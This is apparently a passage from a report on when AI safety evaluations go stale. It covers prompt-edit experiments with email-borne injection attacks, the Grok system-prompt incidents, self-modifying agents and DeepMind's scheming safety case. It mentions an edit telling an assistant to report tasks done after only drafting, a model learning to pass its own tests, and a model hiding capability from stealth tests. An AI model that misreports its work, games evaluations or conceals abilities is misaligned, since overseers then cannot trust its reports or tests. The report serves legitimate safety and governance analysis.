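Shortening the instructions also made both models refuse more legitimate requests. The researchers saw this when they tried a two-sentence prompt for requests that looked harmless. The prompt kept only "spotlighting", a technique that marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from instructions. A team that tested only for injection would have missed the extra refusals.

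*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), by the developers of the personal health assistant Kicker, reports a larger comparison. They wrote two deliberately risky edits to the assistant's instructions. The "autonomy" edit told it to accept reasonable offers on the owner's behalf and to report a task as done after drafting a reply. The "stress" edit added pressure to empty the inbox, share requested details and ask fewer questions. They ran 28 attacks, mostly hidden in emails, five times each on every model, and counted violations such as disclosing private information or making commitments without permission.

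| Model | Violations in 140 runs, original instructions | With the autonomy edit | With the stress edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21 | 39 | 55 |

The stress edit hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol but raised the violation rate of Qwen3-14B from 15% to 39%. A team could therefore approve an edit after careful tests on one model and find the problem only after switching to a cheaper model months later, even though the edit and the switch had each passed a separate review.

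### The Grok incidents of 2025

A change to instructions alone can cause a serious failure in a system already in public use. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a rogue employee or a faulty update altered Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes two incidents involving changes to Grok's prompt. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and Donald Trump were spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had changed the prompt without approval. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said that someone had bypassed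 its review process and altered the prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. The company promised stricter reviews, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of its prompts.

The third incident was an accident. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July added outdated instructions to the ones Grok received. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

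xAI then removed or varied individual instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour, a procedure known as ablation. It blamed three lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Together they led Grok to echo whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. Two of the three are ordinary advice on style, so a reviewer looking only for instructions about safety might have let them through.

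A copy of the full statement on the website *groks instructies* also says that the change was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using Grok models was affected. There is therefore no reason to expect that a new safety test of the model alone would have revealed the problem. xAI said that it normally tests each new model first by itself and then together with Grok's prompt and tools. The statement does not explain why these procedures failed to catch the problem with the July update.

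xAI's published prompts didn't help outsiders to spot the change either. Simon Willison noticed that the "tell it like it is" line did not appear anywhere in their history. Code can add instructions after someone has edited and published the prompt file, so a team should record the complete text that the model receives, not only the file.

The explanation of the July incident comes from xAI itself. PolitiFact reports that, besides the update, xAI had revised Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend. The ablation tests are still better evidence than the timing alone, because they involved changing the suspected instructions directly.

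The incident then affected a newer model through its web searches. Willison (2025) quotes an xAI statement that Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet. It found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and used that in its answer. xAI responded by editing the prompts again. Grok's earlier output had in effect become a retrieval source for a later model, although nobody on the team had added it.

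### Agents that change themselves

In all the changes so far, a person decided to alter the agent or at least released the code that did. Some agents also revise their own memories, skills or prompts while they work. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, describe the process as a loop:

1. The agent carries out a task.
2. It receives feedback, such as whether the task succeeded.
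3. An update mechanism proposes changes based on what happened.
4. A selection rule picks one of them, or none.
5. The system stores the selected change, and the agent uses it in later tasks.

The survey's main point is that stored information that is harmless in itself can become unsafe when the agent reuses it for longer, more widely or with more authority than the original situation justified. Suppose the refund agent refunds a regular customer without a photo of the damage, because a colleague has already inspected the parcel. That refund is correct, but the agent then saves a rule that damaged parcels don't need photos and applies it to every customer. This happens without an attack, and each log entry looks like good service.

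Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store information from permission to act on it. For example, a customer's email can be worth keeping as a record of what the customer said, but keeping it doesn't authorize the agent to make a payment. They also warn that an update's success shows only that the update was useful. If the rule for selecting updates rewards task success but omits some safety requirements, repeated selection can gradually make the agent less safe.

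Such changes are also hard to reverse. The survey found that most research deals with keeping bad information out or stopping it from taking effect. There is little evidence on how to repair everything derived from a bad entry, or on whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning.

In one test in *Safe Personal RSI*, the developers deleted a travel itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone from the database. After the assistant had been idle for 11 minutes, an entry with the itinerary reappeared. The original content and the conversation history were still there, so the system could extract the same fact again. The developers had used the function that deletes a single entry and did not test a more thorough one that also clears summaries and cancels background work.

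### Does learning during deployment make evaluations obsolete?

A pre-deployment evaluation assumes that people will use the same system that the evaluators tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that this assumption fails under continual learning, in which a model's weights change as it serves users. Its example is an invented coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Users sometimes object, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. The assistant learns that people who object usually have legitimate purposes, so it refuses less and less. After six months, the evaluation no longer describes the model in use.

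Continuous testing may not solve this, because the assistant could learn from the tests how to pass them. The essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its evaluated state, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that stay fixed. It acknowledges that none of these methods is fully developed, and that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models when the essay was published in January 2026.

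The essay excludes memory and retrieval from its argument on the grounds that a developer can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. This overstates the difference for agents. An agent's memory is part of the configuration tested, so that configuration can cease to exist even if the weights stay the same. The itinerary test also shows that deleting a memory entry does not always remove its influence.

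An agent can learn continuously without each change taking effect immediately. The developer can hold changes back, test them on a copy of the agent, and release a new version only if the copy passes. Discarding what the copy learns during the tests would also keep the agent from learning to pass them. The deployed system is then a series of fixed versions, each with its own evaluation.

*Safe Personal RSI* tests such a gate for changes to prompts. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, though the developers wrote the two edits themselves.) The procedure works as follows:

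1. Run the current and proposed instructions on the same test cases, and repeat any case that fails.
2. Undo parts of the proposed change to find out which part causes the failure.
3. Try to repair it, at most twice.
4. Adopt the result only if its highest risk score in any category is at most 0.1 and no higher than the current version's, and it also passes a check on task performance and cost.
5. Otherwise, keep the current instructions.

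The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt the two risky edits, 12 because of risk and 8 because of performance. It accepted the autonomy edit on GPT-5.6 Luna, which led to one violation in 140 later runs. On Qwen3-14B, the gate kept the original instructions and so avoided the increases to 39 and 55 violations. But a gate that rejected everything would have scored 21 out of 21, and the experiment doesn't show how well this gate distinguishes good edits from bad ones in ordinary use.

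The evidence on repairs is mixed. None of the 20 attempts to use ready-made clauses to repair an edit passed verification. In a separate study, a repair written by a language model reduced violations on GPT-5.6 Luna from 9 in 84 runs to none, and the agent completed more tasks safely. A broad handwritten rule about the owner's authority did equally well, so a team might get the same benefit from a clear instruction with far fewer resources.

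The developers acknowledge that the gate gives no statistical guarantee. It also compares only the highest risk score across categories. If misleading reports are the most frequent violation, disclosures of private information could increase without affecting the comparison, as long as they stayed less frequent than misleading reports. Sun and colleagues' calculation showed that a gate that allows many attempts will eventually admit some bad updates by chance.

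Gating therefore answers only part of the objection. It gives the team a fixed version of the agent to evaluate when changes have to pass through the gate, but an agent that writes notes during every conversation also changes between releases. The team would have to gate each note, clear the notes regularly, or ensure that no note can authorise an action. Even a well-tested prompt leaves other weaknesses in place. When the Kicker developers tried to write an email draft with read-only access, the assistant's own software failed to block the request. The simulated email provider rejected it, and would have done so regardless of the assistant's instructions.

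## Working out which results a change affects

To deal with the new model and the new tool, the web shop's team could repeat every test, or it could work out which results the two changes affect and repeat only those tests. Engineers call the second approach change-impact analysis. It requires declared dependencies, which are records of the components each result relies on and how strongly. It also requires a description of each change that states which component changed and by how much. The team then uses the strength of the dependency and the size of the change to look up one of four effects in a table: no effect, review, retest or invalid.

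Srivastava's R-BED, published in November 2026, specifies a detailed version of this method called the Evidence Validity Register. Nobody has tested it. Srivastava describes the values in its table as illustrative defaults. The only software for it is a demonstration script that applies the table to his invented refund agent.

### The Evidence Validity Register

The register holds a record for each piece of evidence that a claim or an authorisation relies on. The table below shows a record for the web shop's injection test, assuming that the shop set a limit of 5% before the test and has named an owner for this failure mode.

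| Field | Injection test (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Hidden text steers the agent in at most 5% of attempts |
| Test and traces | Injection test set, version 2; location of the 300 transcripts |
| Configuration | Exact versions of the model, instructions, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, controls and monitoring |
| Operating conditions tested | Test copy of the shop |
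| Date of the evidence | 12 March 2026 |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 0.7% to 4.3% |
| Review-by date, and optional hard expiry | 12 September 2026; 12 March 2027 |
| Invalidation triggers (compulsory if the claim concerns severe or irreversible harm) | New model; removal of the provider's injection filter |
| Required reassessment | Repeat all 300 attempts |
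| Authorisation that depends on it | Refunds without human approval |
| Declared dependencies | Critical: model, safeguards. Relevant: instructions, list of tools. Peripheral: order database |

When a component changes, the team records which one it is and whether the change is patch, minor or major. It then looks up how the change affects each record that lists that component.

| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
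|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"No effect" means the team only logs the change. "Review" means a person has to confirm that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the team can't use the evidence for new decisions until it has repeated the test, although the evidence may still support an existing authorisation until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the team can't rely on that evidence for the claim any more.

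Srivastava adds six rules for using the table:

- *E1.* A change affects a record only if the record lists the changed component. If a record lists no components at all, any change larger than a patch puts it on "retest". Srivastava regards an undeclared dependency as a defect in the record.
- *E2.* A claim becomes unresolved when its evidence is invalid. If the evidence is on "retest", the claim stays supported until the deadline, but the team can't use it to justify giving the agent more authority.
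- *E3.* If an authorisation depends on evidence that becomes "retest" or "invalid", the person or body responsible must review the authorisation. The register doesn't make that decision.
- *E4.* An authorisation can't outlast the hard expiry of any evidence it depends on.
- *E5.* A supported claim about severe or irreversible harm needs at least one record in the register, and expired evidence can't keep a claim supported.
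- *E6.* The register doesn't model the build-up of many patches, so each organisation should set its own limit on cumulative change.

### The refund agent after two changes

In March, the shop's only over-limit result was that 300 attempts through the agent produced no payments. Suppose the team has since sent 299 over-limit requests directly to a test copy of the payment server, which rejected them all. The claim that over-limit refunds don't go through now depends mainly on the server's check, while the injection result depends mainly on the model.

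| Record (invented) | Critical dependencies | Relevant dependencies | After the model replacement (major) | After the bank-details tool (major change to the list of tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test of the limit check, 0 of 299 | Limit check | None | No effect | No effect |
| Over-limit attempts through the agent, 0 of 300 | Limit check | Model, instructions | Retest | No effect |
| Injection, 6 of 300 | Model, safeguards | Instructions, list of tools | Invalid | Retest |
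| Agent replaces a customer's account number | No record | No record | Nothing to look up | New record needed |

The injection result is no longer valid, so the claim that hidden text steers the agent in at most 5% of attempts is unresolved until the team repeats the test. The team also has to repeat the over-limit attempts through the agent, but the direct test of the server remains valid in the meantime.

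The table's result for the new tool depends on how the team worded the injection record. The team listed the set of tools as a dependency, so adding a tool counts as a change. If they had listed order lookup, refund and email separately, none of the three would have changed, and the table would have returned "no effect".

No old record covers changing a customer's account number. Srivastava's principle is that every intervention is a new claim and needs its own evidence, so the shop has to add a claim, such as that hidden text can't make the agent change an account number, and mark it unresolved until the team tests it. If the team then adds a safeguard, such as asking the customer to confirm the new number by email, it needs evidence that the safeguard works too. Rule E2 also affects the order of the changes. The tool gives the agent more authority, so the shop can't justify adding it with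 results marked "retest" or invalid because of the model replacement.

In Srivastava's own refund-agent example, similar evidence gets a different verdict. A major model change invalidates the over-limit evidence because the record lists the model as a critical dependency. But the claim is that the server rejects over-limit refunds whatever the model produces, and the testers forced the requests instead of waiting for the model to make them. It is hard to see how a new model would undermine that evidence. Srivastava calls the declared dependencies illustrative assumptions, chosen to reproduce a table in his earlier specification. Two teams with the same evidence could therefore look up the same change and get "no effect" and "invalid", depending on what each had declared.

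### Dependencies that nobody listed

The table can only be right if the list of dependencies is complete, and for a language model there are reasons to doubt that it ever is. Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that "changing anything changes everything". A trained model processes its inputs together, so adding a sentence to a tool's description can change how much weight the model gives to the refund rules, even if the rules stay the same. Taken literally, the maxim makes every component a critical dependency of every result. The team would then have to review or repeat everything after each change, and the register would only add paperwork.

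The best reply is that the maxim applies only to what passes through the model. The payment server compares two numbers, and the team can confirm from the version history that nobody has altered its code, so a result about that check can have a short and nearly complete list of dependencies. Since a result about the model's behaviour can't have such a list, the safest dependency to declare for the injection test is "everything the model reads", including the instructions, tool descriptions and memory.

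Even for the server, the reply holds only while all payments go through the server. If a future tool let the agent issue store credit without using the server, the direct test would still be accurate, but it would no longer show that the agent can't give away more than 100 euros.

Rule E1 gives little protection when a record lists only some of its dependencies. It marks a record that lists no dependencies "retest", but it marks a record that lists four of its five dependencies "no effect" when the fifth changes, so an incomplete list can be worse than a blank one. The missing dependency might be something the team doesn't think of as part of the agent, such as the way a provider serves the model. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a dependency because processing requests in batches can change the output.

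*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a proposal for engineering teams that work with AI, closes this gap by letting teams reuse evidence only if its dependencies are unchanged and the list of dependencies is complete. For example, a new model may invalidate a code review that involved a model, but not a cryptographic proof of which source code went into a build. The proposal also adds "unknown" to the possible verdicts. Its rule is stricter than R-BED, but nobody can show that the list of dependencies is complete for a model's behaviour, so a team that applied the rule honestly would often have to answer "unknown".

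*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of agents that produce documents, software and other work, agrees with Srivastava that dependencies should be declared because stale evidence can otherwise look current. But it finds too little evidence across different kinds of work to settle on one mechanism.

### Judging the size of a change before testing

The team has to label a change patch, minor or major before it knows what the change does. R-BED gives no test for choosing between these labels, so a team will probably go by how much it altered, calling a new model major and a reworded instruction a patch.

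These labels can understate a change's effect. The Kicker developers' "stress" edit added only a few instructions but more than doubled one model's violation rate. If a team had declared the instructions a relevant dependency and labelled the edit a patch, the table would have returned "no effect".

A team can reply by measuring the size of a change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for language-model systems that can answer, abstain or hand a request to a person, suggests a statistic for this:

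*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) and *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) are the old and new versions' outcomes for it. The shop could run both versions of its agent on 200 stored requests and record whether each version refunds, refuses or asks a colleague. If the outcomes differ for 14 requests, *D* is about 7%. The team should also run the old version twice, because a model can give different answers to the same request. If those two runs differ on 12 requests, the change has probably had little effect on these outcomes.

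*D* ignores differences within a type of outcome, as *RADE* acknowledges, so a refund to the wrong account still counts as a refund. *D* also can't show a change in resistance to hidden text unless some of the 200 requests contain hidden text. Measuring *D* requires running the new version, so the objection largely holds despite this reply. The team runs a small test, instead of guessing the size of the change, to help it decide whether to run a large one.

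*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) divides the test set for a bug-fixing agent into groups of similar tasks and runs a few representative tasks from each group on the new version. It compares the agent's logs with those of the old version to predict which groups have probably got worse, so that the team can test those first. Testing in the predicted order found affected groups faster than testing in a random order, on every dataset and testing budget tried. All the trials were on bug fixing, where the logs show a familiar sequence of steps, and nobody has shown that the method finds safety failures.

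### Changes that combine or accumulate

The impact table covers each change separately, but Zhang and colleagues found pairs of updates that were safe alone and unsafe together. A team can deal with part of this problem by treating changes that go live together as one change and testing the final configuration. If the shop repeated its injection test on the new model before connecting the bank-details tool, the result would apply to an agent it never intends to run.

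This doesn't help with records for which each change separately has "no effect", because the team never repeats those tests. The team could adopt a stricter rule, such as requiring at least a review after any two changes to a record's dependencies. That would catch more interactions between changes but also cause more unnecessary reviews, and nobody has measured how the two compare.

Small changes can also add up. The injection record lists the instructions as a relevant dependency, and a patch to a relevant dependency doesn't affect whether the result is current. The shop could patch its instructions every week until no sentence from March remained, and the register would still list the result as current. Rule E6 leaves this to the organisation.

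Because each record stores the configuration tested, a team can judge every edit by comparing the resulting instructions with the version tested in March. This works well for text, but less well for an agent's memory, which may change after every conversation. The review-by date limits how long accumulated changes can go unnoticed, though six months would be a long time for an agent that changes weekly.

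### Invalid unless someone shows otherwise

Under R-BED, a result generally stands unless a listed dependency changes. The opposite default is that any change invalidates a result unless someone shows that the result still holds. Reynolds's account of projection is closer to this second default. If the test conditions differ from the conditions of use, he requires someone to show that the difference is harmless, and he does not accept a shared product name or version family as evidence of continuity.

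Aviation has a working example in DO-330, a standard for software tools that help engineers build or check aircraft software. One such tool checks whether source code follows a set of rules. Before engineers can rely on it in place of a manual check, they have to qualify it by giving assurance that it is at least as dependable as the manual process. Pothon's guide to the standard, *DO-330/ED-215* (2013), explains what the applicant must do to reuse a qualified tool.

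| Situation | What DO-330 requires | Comparable case in the web shop (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Confirmation that the version, data, requirements and environment are the same, and that the project demands no higher level of qualification | The shop keeps its agent and settings |
| Only the tool's environment has changed, for example through a new workstation | Evidence that the test environment still represents the real one, and an analysis of the user's own checks | The shop moves to a new order database |
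| The tool itself has changed | An impact analysis that identifies what the applicant must verify again | The shop replaces the model |

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarizes the rule for a changed environment as "the default is invalidation", with the burden of proof on the applicant. That wording is Zietsman's interpretation, since Pothon's guide describes the required analyses without stating a default. But the applicant does bear the burden of proof, and US regulators apply it elsewhere too. Under the FAA's *AC 20 115D*, a developer who claims no significant changes to previously accepted software processes should support the claim with an analysis of the changes.

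Zietsman also argues that a tool needs requalification if a change affects the relationship between its outputs and the certification objectives, regardless of the size of the change. This avoids R-BED's problem with patches and major changes. If the web shop's team reworded an instruction, they would ask whether the new wording could affect how likely the agent is to obey hidden text, even if they had changed only a few words.

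Like R-BED, DO-330 uses impact analysis to decide what to verify again after a change, rather than requiring a full repeat of the tests. The two differ when the analysis can't determine whether a change affects a result. If a component that nobody listed changes, the result remains valid under R-BED, but under DO-330 as Zietsman reads it, the result lapses because nobody has shown that the change is harmless.

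Zietsman applies the principle to documents that govern AI systems, such as system prompts and company policies, rather than to test results. He wants each document to state what would make it expire, but none of the 34 in his sample did. Language models scored the documents using criteria he designed himself. He acknowledges that this is circular, but an expiry condition is easier to judge than most of his criteria.

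Extending the default to an agent's test results is harder than applying it in aviation. Engineers can trace which functions of a conventional code checker a change affects, but not which of a language model's behaviours a new sentence in its prompt affects. Zietsman himself notes that aviation's methods don't work for AI systems because their behaviour is statistical. An applicant will therefore often have to repeat at least part of the test to show that a change is harmless.

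### What each default costs

| | Valid unless a listed dependency changes | Invalid unless someone shows otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | The team relies on a stale result | The team repeats a test that gives the same answer |
| When the team notices | After a failure or at the next scheduled test | Immediately, in time and money |
| What the default needs in order to work | Complete lists of dependencies | Someone who can reject a weak justification |

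Suppose the shop makes 52 changes in a year: three model replacements, one minor change to the limit check and 48 patches to the instructions. Its three existing tests take 899 attempts in total. If it repeats them all after every change, it makes 46,748 attempts a year. With the impact table, it makes 2,399. At 10 cents an attempt, the yearly cost is about 4,675 euros without the table and 240 euros with it.

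Most of the saving comes from the 48 patches, since a full repeat after each one would cost about 90 euros. If relying on a stale result would cost the shop 5,000 euros, the repeat is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1.8% chance of preventing that loss. Judging by the effects of small instruction edits in experiments, many patches could exceed that threshold. Writing and checking a justification for skipping the test might also take more than 90 euros of an engineer's time, so running the test may be cheaper. The same comparison can rule out repeating expensive tests. If the shop pays outside experts 20,000 euros to attack its agent for two weeks, repeating that after every patch would not be justified even if it were certain to prevent a 5,000-euro loss.

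Constant repetition also produces false alarms. The test supports the 5% claim only if at most 7 of 300 injection attempts succeed. An agent whose true rate is still 2% would have 8 or more successes in about a quarter of repeats. The shop's tests would fail to support the claim about 13 times a year even though nothing was wrong, and staff might learn to ignore the result. Larger tests would produce fewer false alarms but cost more.

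It therefore makes sense to choose a default for each kind of evidence. Cheap automated tests of the model's behaviour can run after every change, with enough attempts to keep false alarms rare. Impact analysis is more useful for expensive work such as expert attacks, and for controls whose code the team can show is unchanged. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a paper on autonomous systems, proposes recording in advance how much it would cost to renew the evidence for each safety claim. After a change, the team uses that cost and the claim's importance for safety to decide which evidence to renew first.

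*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a simpler version for tests that take few resources to run. The team keeps a small, fixed set of tests and runs all of it after a change to the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents, or after a major update to those documents, so no one has to declare which test depends on what. But the list of changes was written for language-model features and omits tools and permissions. The bank-details tool would therefore not trigger a run, and a fixed set would not contain a test for the failure that tool makes possible.

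A team can also reuse part of an old result. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a coding agent with new rules for refusing risky actions. The old log still showed what would happen up to the point where a new rule would have made a different decision from the old one. Where the new rule would have refused an action and let the agent try again, the researchers restored the saved state and ran the agent from there. From the log alone, they could not tell whether either of two new rules was acceptable. With the partial re-runs, they reached the same decisions as in live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. The method assumes that nothing else has changed, so an unannounced update to the model would make the reused results misleading.

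Silent updates also limit what stricter defaults can achieve, because a team can't treat a result as invalid after a change it doesn't know about. Only expiry dates, monitoring or regular tests can cover that case.

Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants the change also works only if someone else judges the argument. In aviation, the applicant must satisfy a certification authority, and Zietsman notes that the evidence must pass review by someone who did not produce it. At the web shop, the engineer who wants to release the new tool may also be the one who decides that it doesn't affect the old results.

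## Rules for when an evaluation must be repeated

A team can agree in advance on triggers, which are events, dates or thresholds that oblige it to review or repeat an evaluation. Engineers then have less discretion over whether old results still hold, because skipping a test requires an exception that someone else can refuse.

### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a date. If the shop repeats its injection test every six months, it will eventually pick up the effects of silent updates and new attack methods, even if nobody on the team has noticed anything unusual. However, the shop will rely on an outdated result for almost six months if the provider changes the model the day after a test, and for three months on average if the change comes at a random time.

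When a rule requires a new evaluation for a named event, such as a new model or tool, the team can test the change before it reaches customers. This matters most when a single change can have a drastic effect. But the team has to know when the event happens. A rule that required a test after every edit to Grok's published prompt file would not have applied in July 2025, because the change came from a code update.

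A measured shift in behaviour can reveal a change that nobody announced or listed. The shop could send its agent 20 attacks a week and repeat the full test whenever two or more succeed. If the injection rate rose from 2% to 10%, the team would have a 61% chance of noticing in any one week, whatever the cause. If the rate stayed at 2%, the rule would still trigger about three unnecessary full tests a year. It would also miss any failure that the weekly attacks aren't designed to cause, such as a changed account number.

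A capability threshold obliges a developer to act when a model comes close to being able to do something very dangerous, so that the developer can respond before the model causes harm. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that the model had met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The "critical" designation required stronger safeguards.

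Capability thresholds miss failures that require no new ability. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic did not increase its dangerous capabilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from conventional software. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The update did so much damage because it had privileged access and the ordinary checks had failed.

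A team can combine triggers to cover more of these cases, as R-BED does with review dates and component changes.

### How a safety margin carries a result forward

Developers can't test continuously for dangerous abilities, so they need a reason to rely on the last result until the next test. They can get one by setting an alert level below the dangerous level, which leaves a safety margin. If a model scores below the alert level, they assume that neither it nor its immediate successors will reach the dangerous level before the next scheduled test.

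The alert level *A* can be written as

*A* = *T* − *g* · *t* − *e*

where *T* is the dangerous level, *g* is the fastest rate at which scores are likely to rise, *t* is the time until the developer has tested again and put any new safeguards in place, and *e* allows for tests that understate what the model can do.

In an invented example, the dangerous level is 60 points on a hacking test, scores rise by at most 4 points a month, *t* is six months and *e* is 6 points. The alert level is then 30 (60 − 4 × 6 − 6). A model that scores 28 may really be at 34, and at 4 points a month its successors would reach 60 after six and a half months. If progress sped up to 8 points a month, they would reach 60 in just over three months, probably before anyone had tested again.

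Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses margins of this kind. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Its alert thresholds are meant to show when a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. The company may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes the margin too small. The framework gives no figures for the margins or the expected rate of progress, so outsiders can't check whether the margins are large enough.

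The framework also allows Google DeepMind to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, provided the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company relax the rule after seeing the result.

The same reasoning works for a failure rate. The upper bound on the web shop's injection rate in March was 4.3%, 0.7 percentage points below the 5% limit. If better attacks raised the rate by 0.2 points a month, that margin would be gone in three and a half months, before the September review date. The result would last six months only if at most 4 of the 300 attacks had succeeded, instead of 6.

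A margin allows for gradual growth but not for the sudden jumps that a new harness can cause by multiplying a model's score. Google DeepMind tries to account for this by testing models with suitable harnesses and extra computing power, so the results also cover systems people are likely to build with the model. A margin based on those tests may still be too small if someone later finds a much better way to use the model.

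### How long DeepMind's scheming case stays valid

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. According to the safety case, a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation well enough to exploit it. The company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

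The case covered "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed the case in April 2026, call this limit informal because no measurable criterion supports it. Gemini's model card uses a safety margin instead. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will also stay below it.

The reviewers' main concern is that Google DeepMind is working to improve the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. An assistant is more useful if it understands its situation, plans creatively and can work out what other people believe, but these abilities also help a model to scheme. A developer therefore can't assume that the safety margin will last just because nobody intends to make the model more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues want the safety case to explain why it should remain valid despite this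 work, and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

They also recommend that developers name the conditions for a new assessment in advance:

- an update to the model;
- a jump in capability found by continuous evaluation;
- a change in where or how people use the model;
- new information about threats.

The safety case should also state the model version, the deployment context and the capability thresholds beyond which it no longer holds. The reviewers argue that without controls on changes and repeated testing, safety evidence for version *X* "provides no guarantee for version *X*+*δ*", where *δ* is any later change. The developer therefore needs a working procedure to establish that an update has not undermined the existing safety case, but does not need a new case for every small update.

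Any margin based on tests for stealth can also disappear without the developer noticing, because a model that becomes stealthy enough can hide its ability from the tests. Its score may stay low while the danger grows. The reviewers found that the case contained no argument that this had not already happened, and no plan for detecting it.

The review doesn't propose a replacement for the four-month period or specify how large a capability jump should count. The reviewers had only limited contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They applied the stricter standard for a release decision. They found that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack these abilities in real use. If they are right, the case needed more evidence from the start, and an expiry date would not have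 solved the problem.

The current *Frontier Safety Framework*, published ten days before the review, addresses part of this criticism. It introduces a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind promises periodic assessments of misalignment risk for models that reach this threshold, but does not specify how often.

### What three developers have committed to

Nine AI companies state in their safety policies how often they evaluate their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ considerably in what they require, and all three companies have changed their rules or procedures in 2026.

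Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version that year. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures, so the table draws on both OpenAI documents.

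| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A date; the public release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model that poses significantly greater risks | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold; a model's move from research to internal use, or from there to public release | The first external release of a new frontier model; a later version with material new abilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks; an alert threshold |
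| Interval | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model | None stated | None fixed for most models; "periodic" for models that reach the stealth threshold |
| What the company redoes | Its analysis of the risks of all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, or of one model between reports | Its evaluation of the model and the safeguards | A full capability assessment; after an alert, a closer analysis and a response plan |
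| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A safety review, which the Safety Advisory Group may examine and a board committee may oversee | "The appropriate governance function" |

Of the three, only Anthropic has a fixed schedule, and it applies to reports rather than evaluations. Each Risk Report must include evaluation results for the models it covers, but the policy's rules for these reports don't require Anthropic to repeat an evaluation each time, so a new report can contain an old result. The reports also don't appear with each model release.

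The policies also differ on changes outside the model. Anthropic commits either to keep its safeguards as a Risk Report describes them or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. Readers may therefore learn of a weaker safeguard months after the change. Google DeepMind checks for material changes in capability when it completes a round of post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Connecting a new tool to a released model would not trigger this check, because it involves no post-training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers significant changes in the conditions under which it deploys an existing model.

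Many of these triggers depend on the developer's judgement. Anthropic decides whether a model is "significantly more capable", and Google DeepMind decides whether new abilities are "meaningful" and whether they undermine its earlier reasoning. Anthropic plans to commission a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but this review covers whether the company followed procedures, such as deadlines for reports, and not whether the reports' conclusions are correct. Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to assess a report's content only when the report covers extremely capable models and omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for it.

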